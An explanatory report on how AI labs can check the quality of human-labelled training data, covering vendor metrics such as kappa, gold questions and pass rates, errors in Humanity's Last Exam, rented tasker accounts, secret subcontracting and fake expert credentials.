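Dzieza reports that time limits and pay fell during Mercor projects, which made some inputs cheaper. The retail expert who turned to chatbots is the closest case to quality fade, because shorter time targets made the work worse in ways the client couldn't easily see. But Midler's definition requires the supplier to lower quality deliberately, and nothing in the account suggests that Mercor intended this.

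Quality can also improve during a contract. Taskers learn what the lab wants, and vendors tighten their checks or remove some of the people who cheat, as Scale may have done. Neither Dzieza's investigation nor the reporting on Scale gives error rates for successive batches, so they don't show whether quality rose or fell overall.

A lab with old batches in storage could measure quality fade directly. It could take 200 items from a vendor's first batch and 200 from its tenth, remove the dates, mix the items and have the same experts grade them all. If 5 percent of the early items and 12 percent of the later ones contained errors, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The experts should also rate each item's difficulty, so that the lab doesn't blame the vendor for errors that came from asking harder questions.

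## How vendors' quality figures stop measuring quality

Regrading old batches takes experts' time, so a lab may rely instead on the quality figures a vendor sends with each delivery. These might include how often taskers agreed, how they scored on gold questions and what share of items passed review. Such figures can be informative when nobody's pay depends on them, but they become less reliable once the vendor or its taskers need a good score.

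Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who noticed a version of it in British monetary policy in 1975. Once people have a reason to raise a measure, they find ways to raise it without improving what it was supposed to track. When the chemist skipped checks that the lab didn't pay for, the lab had no figure for the neglected work. The problem here is different because the lab has a figure and it looks good.

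### Agreement between taskers

When two chemists independently choose the same answer, it is most likely because that answer is better. But raw agreement can be misleading. If 95 percent of chatbot answers are safe, and two taskers each mark 95 percent of them "safe" at random without reading any, they will agree about 90 percent of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the share of items on which two taskers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label, then

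κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two taskers who never read anything score about 0.

Kappa doesn't correct for copying. Suppose answer A is better in half of 100 chemistry comparisons, so chance agreement is 50 percent. Two chemists each get 90 right and make their mistakes independently. Two other taskers paste every comparison into the same chatbot, which gets 60 right, and make two errors between them when copying its choices. The expected kappa is 0.64 for the chemists and 0.96 for the copiers, even though the chemists' labels are much more accurate.

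| Pair | Correct answers, each | Items they agree on | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful chemists | 90 | 82 | 0.64 |
| Same chatbot | About 60 | 98 | 0.96 |

A lab that set a minimum kappa of 0.8 would reject the chemists' work and accept the chatbot's. It would also accept work if one tasker had copied from the other, or if a whole team had followed the same wrong tip in Slack.

A vendor can also raise kappa itself, by dropping the items its taskers disagreed on. If it removes the chemists' 18 disagreements, their kappa on the remaining 82 items is 1. But the dropped items were probably the hardest comparisons, and Wu's experiments suggest that the labels on hard comparisons affect a reward model most. A vendor selling preference data may feel forced to do this, because people with different tastes won't reach a kappa of 0.8 honestly.

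A lab can look for copying by checking how often both taskers get the same item wrong. The two careful chemists are both wrong on about one item in 100, while the chatbot pair are both wrong on nearly 40 in 100. The lab can also compare the taskers' agreement rate with their accuracy. Two people who work independently and agree 98 percent of the time must each be right about 99 percent of the time, so if an expert checks 50 of their answers and finds 20 mistakes, they weren't working independently. Both tests require each tasker's original answers, but a vendor may deliver only the merged result.

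### Gold questions that taskers recognize

Copying a colleague's mistake doesn't help with gold questions, but these work only as long as taskers can't tell them from ordinary items.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed how a group of workers could identify gold questions, the test questions with known answers. They had published the idea two years earlier in *All That Glitters Is Gold*. The method works because gold questions are expensive to write, so platforms have to reuse them. In one example, a job has 100 gold questions and 2,000 ordinary questions, each of which goes to three people. Every new worker starts with a quiz of ten gold questions. After 50 workers, the average gold question has appeared about five times in quizzes alone, while no ordinary question appears more than three times.

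The attack works by counting how often each question appears. Each participating worker installs a browser plug-in that turns every question into a short code and sends it to a shared server, so nobody has to share the questions themselves or the answers. The server groups similar codes, so it can recognize a gold question even if the platform changes a few words or numbers. It warns workers when a question has appeared suspiciously often.

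Checco and colleagues tested this on the logs of a real job in which 336 people had classified sentences from political texts. They simulated workers who spent time only on the questions the plug-in flagged. Under favourable conditions, these workers finished in a fifth of the original time, and their average score on gold questions stayed above 70 percent, the cutoff below which the platform would have rejected them. On a second, larger job, the plug-in halved the time and reduced accuracy by about 4 percent. A client who looked only at the gold scores would not have known that the workers had not read most of the ordinary questions.

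Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. In an experiment with 244 workers, those with a plug-in that identified the gold questions spent longer on them, but their accuracy on the other questions did not fall. After the first three pages, it was 92 percent, compared with 64 percent for workers without the plug-in. But the people running the job had supplied the plug-in and explained it in the instructions, so the workers knew that someone was watching. The simulation also assumed that every worker took part. If only a tenth did, they would save almost no time. The study shows that the attack is possible, but not that anyone uses it.

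The obvious defence is to write more gold questions, but this is expensive. In Checco and colleagues' example, raising the share of gold from 4.4 to 12.4 percent would add 54 percent to the cost of the job. Always showing the least-seen gold question made almost no difference. A client could also look for workers who agree with others on gold questions but not on ordinary ones, which suggests guessing. Workers could defeat that check by all choosing the first option whenever a question isn't gold, unless the client shuffles the options for each worker.

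Later work has looked for cheaper ways to produce gold questions. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) also warns that workers flag gold questions from small, repeated pools, and suggests generating more of them with software. In their 2025 study of gold questions, Liu and colleagues cite this attack as a danger of using too few. They propose using a reward model to select the comparisons where its confidence is highest. On most of the six datasets they tested, the model matched the human choice on more than 90 percent of the tenth of comparisons with the highest confidence. A lab could use this method to find new gold questions in every batch and have experts check the selection.

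If the gold questions are comparisons that a reward model finds easy, a chatbot will probably find them easy too, so a tasker who pastes everything into ChatGPT may get a near-perfect gold score and still be wrong on the hard items. A lab therefore also needs some gold questions that people get right and chatbots get wrong.

Taskers on a vendor's project can spot gold questions without a plug-in if hundreds of them share a Slack channel and one asks about a question that several others have seen. A lab can detect leaks by adding fresh gold questions of the same difficulty. If a team scores 96 percent on the old ones and 78 percent on the new ones, it has probably learned the answers to the old ones.

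### Pass rates when reviewers are in a hurry

A pass rate is the share of items that a reviewer accepts. It depends on how good the items are, but also on how well the reviewer can tell good from bad. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for people who check a model's answers, and it works equally well for people who check a tasker's. If θ is the true share of good items, s is the chance that a reviewer passes a good item, and α is the chance that they pass a bad one, the pass rate is

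r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Suppose 80 percent of a vendor's rubrics are good. Checking one properly takes 20 minutes, but the vendor requires reviewers to clear 12 an hour, so they check three and pass the other nine unread. Among the rubrics they check, they pass all the good ones and catch 90 percent of the bad ones. A bad rubric then has a 77.5 percent chance of getting through, and the vendor reports a pass rate of 95.5 percent.

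If the vendor dropped the quota and let reviewers check everything, the pass rate would fall to 82 percent, even though the taskers' work hadn't changed. But the lab would get much better data, because reviewers would now send back nearly all the bad rubrics. A lab that chose between vendors by pass rate could easily pick the one with weaker review.

Reviewers face pressures besides quotas. Rejecting an item often means writing an explanation and dealing with an annoyed tasker, whereas passing it takes one click. A reviewer whose manager needs the batch by Friday also knows the manager would prefer a pass.

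To find out how much a pass rate is worth, a lab can plant items that it knows are bad. If it slips 200 into the review queue and 155 pass, α is 77.5 percent. It can measure s with known good items, then rearrange the formula to estimate the true share of good work:

θ = (r − α) / (s − α)

With the figures above, the formula gives 80 percent. If reviewers pass everything, s and α are both 1 and the formula has no answer, because the pass rate contains no information about quality. A lab without planted items can still check whether the pass rate stays the same when the work gets harder.

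### Time per task

Time spent on a task is a weaker measure of quality, but it is useful at the extremes. Nobody can write a good rubric for a complicated procedure in 90 seconds, so a vendor can catch some spam by looking for impossibly fast work.

Average time per task becomes misleading when the vendor sets a target and penalizes people who miss it, because some workers, like Chris at Mercor, will stop the clock and finish unpaid. Such pressure is probably common. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found that more than half of those with an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. The respondents may not be typical, and workers have reason to complain about targets, but a vendor that sees everyone meeting its targets can't tell from the average times whether the complaints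 are justified.

Checco and colleagues point out that workers can hide fast work by doing several tasks at once, so that each appears to take a normal amount of time. They also warn that strict time checks catch honest workers who are quick.

False times tend to be too regular. If taskers record their time honestly, a 2,000-word conversation should usually take longer to rate than a 200-word one, and a few items should take much longer than expected. If the target is 30 minutes and most items take between 27 and 30 regardless of length, taskers are probably fitting their times to the target. A lab needs the time for each item to see this pattern, because an average of 28 minutes looks reasonable.

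### AI-detector scores

AI detectors estimate from a text's wording how likely it is that a machine wrote it. They were most useful when people pasted in a chatbot's answer unchanged. Crowd workers were already using chatbots a lot by 2023. That year, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West used keystroke records and a detector they had trained for the task to estimate that 33 to 46 percent of workers on a small summarizing job had used chatbots. In a later experiment by the same group, the figure was around 30 percent, and asking people not to use chatbots and making it harder to paste text cut it by about half.

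These estimates cover low-paid summarizing work in the first year of ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to how many of a data vendor's chemists use chatbots today. They do show that simple obstacles can help when people cheat mainly to save effort.

Such obstacles do little to stop software that completes the whole job. In a 2025 PNAS study, the political scientist Sean Westwood tested an automated survey respondent built on a language model. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless respondents. It took a realistic time to read each question and typed its answers one key at a time, with occasional typos. Westwood studied surveys rather than training data, but a vendor that relies on easy gold questions, typing records and completion times would be vulnerable to the same kind of software.

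Cox wrote about reviewers on OpenAI projects who may not use AI detectors. A vendor that does report detector scores may be measuring how persistent its taskers are. Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of chatbot answers, but taskers can rewrite and resubmit flagged answers. If each new version has the same 20 percent chance of passing, about two-thirds of the chatbot answers will have passed by the fifth attempt. The vendor can then deliver only the answers that passed and describe the whole batch as free of AI text.

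If the vendor kept the rejected versions of each answer, they would reveal which answers came from a chatbot. A person who wrote an answer themselves might have one rejection, while someone running a chatbot's text through a rewriting tool could have six. A lab can also compare different taskers' answers to the same prompt. Ten chemists explaining why salt melts ice will choose different examples and make different mistakes, so ten answers with the same structure and the same odd error probably came from the same model.

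### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that labs use to test their models, shows how a simple acceptance rule can fill a dataset with errors even if nobody is trying to cheat. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and Scale AI made the exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in Nature, describes its design and the checks they ran.

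Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote the questions. The makers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500, plus co-authorship for anyone with an accepted question. A question qualified only if leading models got it wrong: all of them if it asked for an exact answer, or all but one if it was multiple choice. People made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

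When a lab pays only for questions its model gets wrong, a wrong answer key helps a question qualify, because the model's correct answer is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 30 have wrong keys, and the model solves 90 percent of the sound ones. The lab then buys 97 sound questions and up to 30 with wrong keys, so the error rate rises from 3 percent to up to about 24 percent. With a better model that solves 97 percent of the sound questions, the error rate could reach about 51 percent. Unless the lab also checks the answers, the share of wrong keys will therefore grow as its model improves.

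Human reviewers were supposed to check the questions next, but they had little time to catch wrong answer keys. According to an earlier version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers didn't have to verify a contributor's worked solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. They concentrated on whether the question followed the guidelines. But a question that defeats every leading model is the kind that takes an expert more than five minutes to check.

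In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, checked the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. Using AI analysis and human review, it found that about 29 percent conflicted with the literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

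Before release, the makers had students from leading US universities solve two samples of 200 questions, with the contributors and organizers helping to settle disputes. They estimated from this that experts would disagree with 15.4 percent of the public answers. After FutureHouse's check, a separate review estimated the rate at about 18 percent for biology, chemistry and health questions. The makers replied to FutureHouse that this rate would have been 25 percent if one dissenting expert had been enough to count an answer as wrong, which they considered close to FutureHouse's method. They also argued that a literature search couldn't confirm some answers because they came from contributors' own unpublished experiments.

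These are fair points, and a single reviewer can miss an obscure paper that proves the contributor right. But even by the makers' own figure, nearly one question in six had a disputed answer after two rounds of expert review. A buyer also can't tell an answer that rests on unpublished experiments from a mistake.

The makers announced a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling. A team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 original questions in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions affected only the worked solution, and many of the uncertain questions were hard to verify, so it doesn't follow that three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

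One of the wrong answers concerned a technique for speeding up chatbots, in which a "draft" model guesses the next words and a second model accepts or rejects them. The question asked what share of guesses would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The correct answer is 1, since the two models agree exactly. The contributor gave the answer as "less than 1", reasoning that computer chips introduce tiny rounding differences. A model that understood the theory would have been marked wrong, which helped the question qualify.

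Leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected set, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the question or the answer. However, the team had used models to find suspicious answers and suggest corrections. This may have tilted the new answer keys towards what models tend to say, although human experts made the final decisions.

The same work suggests an easy way to spot wrong keys. Models were often very confident on the questions that turned out to have errors. If several strong models independently give the same answer with high confidence and the key differs, an expert should check that question first. This won't catch a wrong key that the models agree with.

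Nothing suggests that the contributors submitted wrong answers on purpose, and many cared about being named on the paper. A tasker who has until Friday to write three questions that the model gets wrong, and who will never get public credit, has much less reason to double-check an answer key that counts the model's response as wrong.

### The vendor's figures and the lab's own

Suppose a vendor reviews 500 items out of 10,000 before delivery, finds 60 bad ones and fixes them. It can truthfully report that every item in its quality sample is correct. But nobody has read the other 9,500, and about 1,140 of them are probably bad. If the lab drew its own random sample of 500 after delivery, it would find about 57 bad items.

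The two results differ because the vendor could change its sample before reporting, while the lab chose its sample after the vendor could no longer change anything. The vendor also decides whose scores to count. For instance, it might leave dismissed taskers out of its average gold score but keep their items in the batch.

A lab can avoid some of these problems by running the tests itself. When it supplies the prompts for a set of comparisons, it can mix in gold questions without telling the vendor which they are. It can also send the same 300 comparisons to two vendors and calculate kappa between their answers. Taskers at different companies are unlikely to copy from each other, although they may still use the same chatbot. Hidden tests are harder to run when taskers write everything from scratch, because the lab supplies no prompts to hide them among.

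The lab needs the vendor's help to measure working time or reviewers' habits, but it can ask for the underlying records instead of averages: each tasker's original answer, a code that identifies the tasker, the start and finish times, and any rejected versions. It could check these for shared mistakes, suspiciously regular times, and answers that took six attempts to pass. A dishonest vendor could alter the records, but inventing thousands of believable ones takes more work than changing one number in a report.

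A lab's own tests also become less reliable if it keeps using the same questions and pays bonuses based on the results. A second test that doesn't affect anyone's pay helps reveal the problem. If the gold score that determines a vendor's bonus rises from 90 to 97 percent, but its score on equally hard questions that don't affect the bonus stays at 85 percent, the lab should suspect that the vendor has become better at the paid test without improving the data.

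## Rented accounts and unauthorized subcontracting

Gold scores, working times and review histories are recorded per account, so they describe a person only if one person does all the work on that account. Similarly, a vendor's record helps predict the quality of the next batch only if the vendor produces that batch itself.

A tasker can sell, rent or share an approved account, which usually deceives the vendor as well as the lab. A vendor can also pass part of an order to another firm without the lab's permission. The vendor then knows who has the work, but the lab doesn't.

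### The trade in Outlier accounts

Outlier, a platform owned by Scale, recruits worldwide and pays each country's customary rates, so the same person can earn far more through an account registered in Europe or the United States.

Two reporters for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, used false identities to find out how people trade these accounts. They joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members as "Bartolome", using a Spanish phone number. A member called Felix wanted to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name and said he obtained ten accounts a day. The reporters broke off contact when Outlier asked Bartolome for photo identification. They also tried to buy an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The seller, Rehan, asked for $70, then another $30, then another $50. The reporters paid the first two amounts and received nothing.

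For a second experiment, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian who offered taskers 40 percent of his account's earnings. They spoke to six people in Kenya who wanted work. One, Victor, said he handled maths, chemistry and biology, and that the Canadian owner of another account paid him 50 percent. Another, Mugo, said he ran a team of taskers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

At Tudor's rate, a tasker on a $35 account would earn $14 an hour, and the owner would collect $21 without doing the work. *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025) found that Egyptian data workers earned an average of $1.22 an hour, so $14 is more than eleven times as much. The comparison exaggerates the gain, since many of those workers did simpler tasks, but it explains why people would accept less than half of the account's hourly rate.

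The investigation is good evidence that people advertise accounts and look for work on them, but weaker evidence of how much work they do through those accounts. Felix and Rehan had reasons to exaggerate, and although Victor and another tasker sent screenshots, the reporters never watched anyone complete a task on a rented account.

Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts, and Meta removed about 40 of the groups. These numbers don't show how many accounts were sold or rented, because one group may sell hundreds and another may just cheat buyers, as Rehan did.

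Account sharing is older than chatbots and often doesn't involve crime, as when relatives take turns on one account. *How Many Online Workers are there in the World* (2021) cites surveys in which 21 percent of online workers had recently hired other people for a client's work or had at some time used a shared or borrowed account. The figure covers online work in general and may include people who hired a friend with the client's knowledge. In *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), workers described using an adult's identity card to open accounts on freelance sites that don't admit anyone under 18.

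### The suspensions in Nigeria

*How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle* (Ukoh, 2026) describes how Nigerians worked on Outlier by hiding their location. After TikTok creators posted guides to doing this, along with pictures of their earnings, thousands of new accounts appeared. Outlier responded by demanding government identification and freezing thousands of accounts, including those of people who had worked quietly for months. The article is an opinion piece that gives no source for the number of accounts and includes no statement from Outlier.

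Nigerians had few permitted ways to do this work. Scale had closed Remotasks, Outlier's sister platform, to workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024, as Gold reported. A month before the suspensions, Okeke (2026) wrote in *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* that Outlier's app rejected Nigerian phone numbers, though Outlier had some work for Yoruba and Hausa speakers.

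A vendor may freeze an account because its owner moved, even if nobody rented it. Outlier's *Working Location Policy* allows people to work only from the country where it verified them, and it may pause the account of anyone who moves without updating their details. A Nigerian chemist who lies about their location but uses their own name and degree breaks the rules, but the lab still gets the chemist it was promised. If a Spanish chemist passes the checks and then hands the account to someone else, the lab gets work from a person the vendor never verified.

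Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting work. This stops people who invent an identity, but an account owner can pass with their real identity and still rent the account to someone else.

### What a rented account does to the data

When an account is rented, the vendor no longer knows whose ability it is measuring. The renter may still be good at the job. Victor claimed to be an experienced tasker and said that accounts were suspended for poor work, which gives renters a reason to be careful.

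Suppose two people each do half the work on one account. One gets 95 percent of gold questions right and the other gets 65 percent. The account scores 80 percent, so it passes a 70 percent cutoff that the second person would have failed. If the vendor later discovers bad work and closes the account, the vendor also loses the better tasker, while the worse one can rent another account.

Account rental also costs the vendor money, because the vendor pays a European rate for someone it could have hired for less in Kenya. This gives it a financial reason to catch renters, which doesn't apply to other kinds of careless work. That reason is weaker just before a deadline, when closing 40 accounts would leave the batch unfinished.

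### When a vendor passes on the work

The vendor from the earlier example, with 400 of 1,000 items unfinished two days before its deadline, could deliver late, fill the gap with careless work, or pay another firm to do the 400 items. If that firm charged $45 an item, the vendor would still make $5 on each and keep its client.

A vendor may not want to ask the lab for permission to subcontract, because the lab could refuse or hire the subcontractor directly next time. But a lab that doesn't know about the subcontractor can't check its staff or security, and the lab's instructions reach the workers second-hand.

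There seems to be no publicly documented case of a vendor secretly passing an AI lab's order to another firm. The closest evidence comes from fieldwork at companies that label images. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) reports that some of these companies outsource parts of large projects when they are short of staff, and that people elsewhere in the industry described similar layers of subcontracting. The paper doesn't show that companies hide this from clients.

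Many intermediaries work with the client's knowledge. Crossing Hurdles finds recruits for Mercor, an ordinary staffing arrangement. Workers reach Microsoft's rating platform, UHRS, through vendors such as Appen and Clickworker, which handle registration and pay. HITL, a Bulgarian data-labelling company that Fairwork (2025) assessed, openly subcontracts to charities and small firms in Western Asia and sub-Saharan Africa to provide work for refugees.

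The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that secret subcontracting is rare. Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* used public sources to identify at least 30 data-work companies that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Amazon, Google and Meta had refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. A journalist who found a lab's project at an unfamiliar firm would struggle to tell whether the lab had approved it.

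### How each tier's margin reduces the pay

Suppose a lab pays $60 for a rubric that takes 90 minutes to write carefully. The vendor keeps a third, roughly Mercor's share, and pays its tasker $40. If the vendor uses a subcontractor, that firm receives the $40 and keeps a quarter. If the subcontractor's tasker has rented out their account, the account owner keeps half of the remaining $30. The last column of the table assumes that whoever writes the rubric spends only as much time on it as their pay covers at $25 an hour.

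| Who writes the rubric | Pay | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own tasker | $40 | 96 minutes |
| The subcontractor's tasker | $30 | 72 minutes |
| Someone renting that tasker's account | $15 | 36 minutes |

The lab pays $60 in each case, but only the vendor's own tasker has enough time to do the job properly.

Lower pay doesn't always mean less effort, however. If the person renting the account lives somewhere cheaper and will work for $10 an hour, $15 pays for the full 90 minutes. The lab may then get a good rubric, and the intermediaries keep the difference in wages.

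The tiers also reduce any bonus the lab offers. If the lab adds $6 for a rubric that passes review, and each tier takes its usual share, the person renting the account gets $1.50.

### Unauthorized subcontracting in the clothing trade

The best measurements of this behaviour come from clothing factories. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing 1,129 people, major brands whose clothes were made there said they had not placed orders with its factories. An Asian middleman between retailers and factories then began recording when its suppliers sent orders to unauthorized factories.

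*Can Brands Claim Ignorance*, by Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, analysed records of 32,477 orders from 30 buyers to 226 factories between October 2013 and May 2014. The suppliers had subcontracted 36.4 percent of the orders without authorization.

The suppliers' answers were unusually honest. They had to say where the clothes were because the middleman's staff inspected every order. They didn't know that anyone was recording their answers, and the middleman didn't punish them for what they said. To learn how much work its vendors subcontract, a lab could similarly start by asking with each batch and promising not to penalize vendors for their answers.

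Factories differed greatly. Of the 226, 128 never subcontracted without authorization, 72 sometimes did, and 26 did it with every order. Caro and colleagues then estimated how the details of an order changed the probability:

- If the factory had subcontracted its previous order, the next one was about 31 percentage points more likely to go the same way.
- A price 25 percent below the factory's usual one for that type of product added about 3 points.
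- Orders for major brands were about 8 points less likely to end up at an unauthorized factory.
- Each extra month between order and delivery date added between 2.5 and 3 points.

The last result is surprising, because tight deadlines ought to cause more subcontracting. One explanation is that orders with long lead times are mostly for basic clothes, such as plain T-shirts, which small informal factories can make. Another is that managers forget about distant orders until the deadline is close. Either way, a lab can't assume a generous deadline will keep the work with its vendor. If the first explanation is right and carries over to data, simple ratings would be easier to subcontract than expert-written problems.

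A factory's history predicted whether it would subcontract an order much better than the order's details did. A simple model using both was right for about 82 to 85 percent of later orders. Using only the order's details, it was right for about 51 to 67 percent, slightly better than always guessing that the factory would do the work itself.

These are eight months of one middleman's records, mostly for little-known North American brands, and Caro and colleagues decline to generalize to the whole industry. The period may also have been unusual because scrutiny in Bangladesh was intense after the collapse. Only 0.15 percent of orders there went to unauthorized factories, compared with 48 percent in China, though other differences between the countries could explain some of that gap.

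Caro and colleagues also suggest making it easier for subcontractors to get approval, since some may have acceptable conditions but lack the paperwork. A lab could agree to approve or reject a proposed subcontractor within two days, so a vendor in trouble has time to ask.

### Signs that someone else did the work

A vendor that delivers more than its workforce could produce may be using another firm. Suppose it has 50 chemists on a project, each working 20 hours a week, and a rubric takes 90 minutes. They can write about 670 rubrics a week, so a delivery of 1,500 in one week would be more than double their capacity. In the clothing data, one factory delivered more than three times its stated monthly capacity. But the vendor may have moved chemists over from a paused project, or the new rubrics may be easier. The chemists may also be rushing, which is a different problem. The lab can ask how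 many people worked on the batch and when they joined.

Working hours are another clue. If an account in Madrid has always been active in the afternoon and suddenly becomes active only from midnight to six, someone in another time zone may be using it, or the owner may have found a day job. Nearly half of the Egyptian workers whom Raymond and colleagues surveyed had other jobs, and the most common time for data work was between 5 and 9 a.m. Taskers also have to work when tasks appear. Steady submissions for 22 hours a day are much harder to explain as one person's work, although the second person could be a spouse.

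A sudden change in a tasker's writing may mean that a different person has taken over or that the same person has started using a chatbot. If many taskers change at once, the vendor may have subcontracted the work or just issued a new style guide. The lab should ask what instructions changed before accusing anyone.

Any single sign of a rented account will also flag many honest people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accounts are rented, and unusual hours appear in 60 percent of the rented accounts and 10 percent of the others. A lab that relied on unusual hours would flag 30 rented accounts and 95 honest ones. If a change of style were equally informative and unrelated to working hours, about 18 rented accounts and 10 honest ones would show both signs. The vendor could reasonably investigate those 28 accounts individually, but the two signs wouldn't justify banning them all.

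Collecting this evidence means watching taskers, and some of them object. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria in October 2026 about Outlier's tracking and biometric checks. Scale rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators had not established any wrongdoing by early November. A lab can look for most of the signs above in the records it would use to check a vendor's quality figures, without recordings of anyone's screen or face.

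## Checking that expert contractors have the credentials they claim

Anyone with a chemistry textbook can check an answer about why salt melts ice, but judging whether a chatbot gave safe advice to someone with chest pain takes a doctor. A lab buys doctors' ratings because it has few doctors of its own. Its engineers can't tell a cardiologist's rating from a confident impostor's, so they have to rely on the rater's credentials.

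High pay gives people a reason to invent credentials, and chatbots make the lie easier to keep up because someone with no legal training can use one to produce a plausible legal answer in seconds. Vendors don't always check credentials. A former manager said that Scale didn't always verify the degrees clients required for its Bulba project.

### Impostors in expert networks

Expert networks, which charge investors to speak to people with specialist knowledge, already deal with impostors. *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* (Hoffman, 2026), published by the news outlet Semafor, quotes Gemma Postlethwaite, who runs the network GLG, as saying that investors want to talk to "anybody who knows anything about AI". The money has attracted people who fake their expertise, some of them using deepfakes, which are realistic fake video or audio. Networks are responding with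 extra screening and questions designed to trip up AI avatars.

An impostor on an expert network has to talk to the client, who may notice the deception. Persona's *GLG seamlessly verifies experts globally for its insights network*, a case study by a company that sells identity checks, mentions a speaker at an event in Asia whose audience realized that he wasn't who he claimed to be. A data vendor's tasker never meets the client, so nobody at the lab has the chance to notice an impostor.

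Figures from ordinary hiring suggest that fake applicants are a real problem, but don't show how many work for data vendors. In Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025), 37 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders reported deepfakes in video calls of any kind, not just interviews. Biometric Update's *From hiring to management deepfake scams target remote workplace* cites a Gartner forecast that one in four job candidates will be fake by 2028. It also cites a firmer figure from the US Justice Department, that more than 300 American companies unknowingly hired IT workers who were impostors with ties to North Korea.

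### Four questions about a contractor

Vendors often describe their experts as "vetted", which can mean several things. A lab needs the answers to four separate questions:

| Question | Check | Cost | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a real person? | Identity document and live face match | A few minutes | The vendor and its verification company |
| Do they hold the degree or licence? | University registrar or public register | Often free for a licence; a fee and a wait for many degrees | The vendor, though a lab can look up a licence itself |
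| Can they do the task? | Work sample, supervised test or interview | An hour or more of paid time | The vendor, or the lab if it runs the test |
| Is the same person still working? | Repeated face checks | A few minutes each time, and some privacy | The vendor and its verification company |

For an identity check, the applicant photographs a passport or similar document and takes a selfie or short video, and software compares the faces. Someone who knows no medicine can pass honestly. The check also fails if the document's real owner cooperates, as in the account market that AlgorithmWatch investigated. Fake video is another weakness. For Which?'s *Ultra realistic deepfakes herald the next generation of scams*, researchers at Kingston University ran detection tools on eight fake videos, and the tools conclusively identified only three. A live check should detect fakes more reliably because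 the software can prompt the person to move.

Licences are easy to look up. Britain's General Medical Council, for example, publishes a free register of doctors. Most chemists have no licence, so the vendor has to ask their university to confirm their degree, and the university may charge a fee, require the graduate's consent and take several days. Checking a scanned diploma is quicker, but a scan is much easier to forge. Impostors can also use the name of a real doctor they find in a public register, so the vendor has to compare the register with the applicant's identity document. A match with the résumé would prove only that a doctor of that name exists.

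A work sample tests most directly for the work the lab is buying, but an applicant can have a chatbot do it. In a 2024 study, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted AI-written answers to the university's online psychology exams under the names of invented students. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, failed to flag 94 percent of the AI submissions and on average gave them higher grades than real students' work.

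Cheating is harder in a live interview but still possible. The same year, interviewing.io, a site where programmers practise for job interviews, told candidates to use ChatGPT secretly while an interviewer questioned them. Those who got well-known questions passed 73 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those who got new ones. No interviewer reported suspecting cheating. New questions probably offer less protection today because chatbots have improved so much. If software interviewers such as Melvin, which interviewed Katya for Mercor, reuse questions, applicants can also share them with each other.

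A better test is to have a working chemist watch the applicant solve a problem and ask why they chose each step. If both are paid $65 an hour, a one-hour session costs $130, or $130,000 for 1,000 applicants. That gives a vendor good reason to do cheaper checks first and some reason to skip this one altogether.

Even a perfect check at sign-up can't show who is working three months later. Many vendors could repeat the face match at each login, but an account's owner can pass it and then hand the laptop to someone else. Checking in the middle of a session makes this harder but interrupts honest people.

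The lab could ask the vendor for a list of the ID codes of the taskers in the batch, with the checks each person passed, the dates, and the number of attempts, which matters a lot. The lab doesn't need anyone's passport scan.

### What happens to 1,000 applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply to rate medical answers, and 100 are impostors. The vendor's check catches 90 percent of the impostors and rejects 5 percent of the real doctors.

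| | Applied | Refused | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impostors | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Real doctors | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 135 | 865 |

The share of impostors falls from 10 percent to about 1.2 percent, but a third of the people the vendor refused were real doctors. The 10 impostors may also do more than their share of the work. If each impostor works 40 hours a week and each doctor works five around their job, the impostors account for almost 9 percent of the hours.

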